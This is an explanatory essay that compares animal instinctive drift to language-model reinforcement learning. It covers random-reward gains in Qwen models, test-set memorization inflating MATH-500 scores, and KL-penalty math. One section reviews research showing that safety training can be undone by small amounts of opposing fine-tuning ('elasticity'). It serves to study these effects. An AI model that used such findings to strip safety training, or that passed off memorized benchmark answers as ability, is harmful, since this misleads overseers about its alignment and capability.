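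Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons got food whatever they did, and they all ended up pecking the wall. For both the pigeons and the model, reward that did not depend on behavior led to something the learner was already disposed to do. But the pigeons pecked because food had become predictable, and clipping involves no prediction of reward. Neither case is instinctive drift, because there was no trained behavior to displace. Writing code also made the model more accurate.

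The same study contains evidence against drift. Before training, 325 of the model's answers to the 500 test problems contained code. After 150 steps, that number had risen to 410 with random rewards but fallen to 237 with rewards for correct answers. When correct answers were rewarded, code first became more common, then became rarer as the model got better at solving problems in words.

The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had an even stronger habit of writing code, and the habit lowered its accuracy. It used code in 92.2 percent of its answers and solved 39.9 percent of problems when it did, compared with 61.5 percent when it didn't. Rewarding correct answers made it write less code. Under the rewards that changed its approach, an average of 93.9 percent of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to words. Reward weakened a strong pretraining habit that was reducing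 the model's reward, which is the reverse of what happened to the pigs.

### Had the model already seen the test?

The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families, such as Llama and OLMo. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen models' pretraining data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2 percent correctly.

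The team then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged performance. Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat format had lowered the base model's score on MATH-500, so part of the apparent gain on that test came from the model adapting to the format.

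These results are good evidence that memory inflated the MATH-500 scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization as the explanation and traces the retrieval of memorized answers to particular layers of the model. But leaked problems do not explain every gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training on data that is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It argues that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. It also disputes that clipping explains the gains.

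In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the leak is not a full explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo-2, a model from a different family. A copy from early in *mid-training* (a late stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen text) solved 13.5 percent of the problems. Eight runs of training with random rewards raised this score by 26.8 points on average, and four of them ended between 59 and 77.5 percent correct.

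But the effect varied widely across twelve copies from mid-training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. Correct rewards worked much better even on a weaker copy from the end of ordinary pretraining, which started at 2.5 percent and gained 79.5 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Lucky rewards for correct answers cannot explain this difference, because both copies got the same rewards. In another test, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded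 23 percent. Random rewards evidently strengthened something the model already tended to do when told to solve a math problem.

Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, making clipping the main explanation and warning that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the answer, these results are not instinctive drift, because random rewards do not favor any trained behavior that an old habit could displace.

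### Safety training that a little data can undo

In the third line of research, the trained behavior does come first. Ji, Wang and colleagues compare a language model to a spring in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024; published 2025). Training stretches the model away from its pretrained behavior, and further training can let it snap back. They call this *elasticity*.

To test it, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers to questions or positive movie reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better initially but got worse faster and ended up worse than the others. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. It was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

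Ji and colleagues explain this by the amounts of data involved. In their theory, further training changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, a small amount of new data would disturb the safety training roughly a thousand times as much as the pretraining. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they name as its main limitation.

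A second experiment used no examples of bad behavior. The team saved three copies of a model during ordinary training on examples, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Going back was easier than going forward in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the model's error in fitting the answers, although some differences were tiny. With one model and set of examples, the errors were 0.1589 going back and 0.2018 going forward. With another set, they were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

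The return to old behavior in these experiments fails the test because the researchers had stopped reinforcing good behavior. They had replaced the good examples with bad ones, as if a trainer had taught a pig to carry coins and then fed it for rooting. The bad examples also teach bad behavior directly, so the decline alone does not show a pull toward pretraining. The finding that more good training led to a worse final result is stronger evidence of such a pull. If the new examples had simply overwritten the old ones, extra good training should have done no harm.

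### A penalty for leaving the base model

An old habit can also prevail over a new behavior that still earns reward, because many trainers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Wu and colleagues include such a penalty in their statement of GRPO, and Zhao and colleagues used one in most of their runs.

Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, π(*y*) for its present probability and *r*(*y*) for its reward. Training then tries to maximize

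Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the *KL divergence*, is zero when the model matches its base model and grows as the two differ more. β sets the size of the penalty. Here, unlike in the models of animal learning, a higher β makes behavior less responsive to reward.

To find the best probabilities, multiply each π₀(*y*) by e^(*r*(*y*)/β), and divide by the total *Z* of these products so that the results add up to 1. Call the results π\*(*y*). The quantity to maximize can then be rewritten as

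β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)].

The first term does not depend on what the model does. The sum in the second is a KL divergence too, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only when π matches π\*. The best probabilities are therefore

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose the base model is 1,000 times as likely to produce an old response as a new one, and the new response earns 1 more point. Training multiplies the odds of the new response by e^(1/β).

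| Penalty β | Factor e^(1/β) | Final odds for the new response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485,000 to 1 in favor |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 22 to 1 in favor |
| 0.145 | about 1,000 | about even |
| 0.2 | 148 | about 7 to 1 against |
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 to 1 against |

At β = 0.2, the old response remains more likely even though the new one receives a higher reward every time. The model is still following the trainer's objective, because the gain in reward is too small to outweigh the penalty.

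Zhao and colleagues compared much smaller penalties, of 0.001 and 0.01. With the larger penalty, a model that settled on TinyGSM still gave some answers in English and was about as accurate as with the smaller one. But penalties this small cannot easily explain why another model settled on the worse style. If each style is treated as a single response that earns its average accuracy, then at β = 0.01 an advantage of only one percentage point multiplies a style's odds by e, or about 2.7. That is enough to overcome starting odds of about 2.2 to 1 against it. The failure therefore probably came from the course of training rather than from the penalty.

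Models can also favor an old habit when there is no penalty. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues imposed no penalty in their key-and-hammer puzzle, yet rewarding models for using the key made their rare switches to the hammer even rarer. This was not drift either, because the models had never learned to switch reliably.

### A fixed pull and a growing one

A constant penalty can prevent a new behavior from taking hold, but it does not explain why an established one would decline. In the example with β = 0.2, the probability of the new response starts at 0.1 percent and, if training goes smoothly, rises to 13 percent and stays there. The old response remains more common throughout, so it never has to displace the new one.

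A trainer could produce a relapse by first training the model at β = 0.1, where the new response reaches 96 percent, and then raising β to 0.2. The new response would fall to 13 percent even though it still earned its extra point. This would look like the decline in the Brelands' pigs, but it would result from a change in the training rule, whereas the pigs got worse under the same rule.

In the model of Dayan and colleagues, each success strengthens the simulated pigeon's urge to peck, so the pull of the innate act grows even though the rule stays the same. In the language-model example, the natural logarithm of the odds for the new response is 1/β − 6.9. The 6.9 comes from the starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against the new response, and success does not change it. A language model would drift as the pigs did only if success at the new task also strengthened the old habit.

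That could happen, since rewarding one kind of answer can make others more likely. To look for it, an experimenter could pretrain models from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did. One group's pretraining data would include many examples of a rival habit, and a control group's would include none. The experimenter would train both groups on a behavior that earned more reward until they produced it almost every time, then continue for many times as long with the same reward and penalty. If only the first group returned to the rival habit and lost reward by doing so, that would be instinctive drift.

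The length of such a run matters because the pigs' decline was slow to appear. Shao and colleagues' main results come from 300 training steps, and Mao and colleagues' from 500. Runs of that length could easily end before a slow relapse began, so the lack of a clear case so far is only weak evidence that language models cannot drift.
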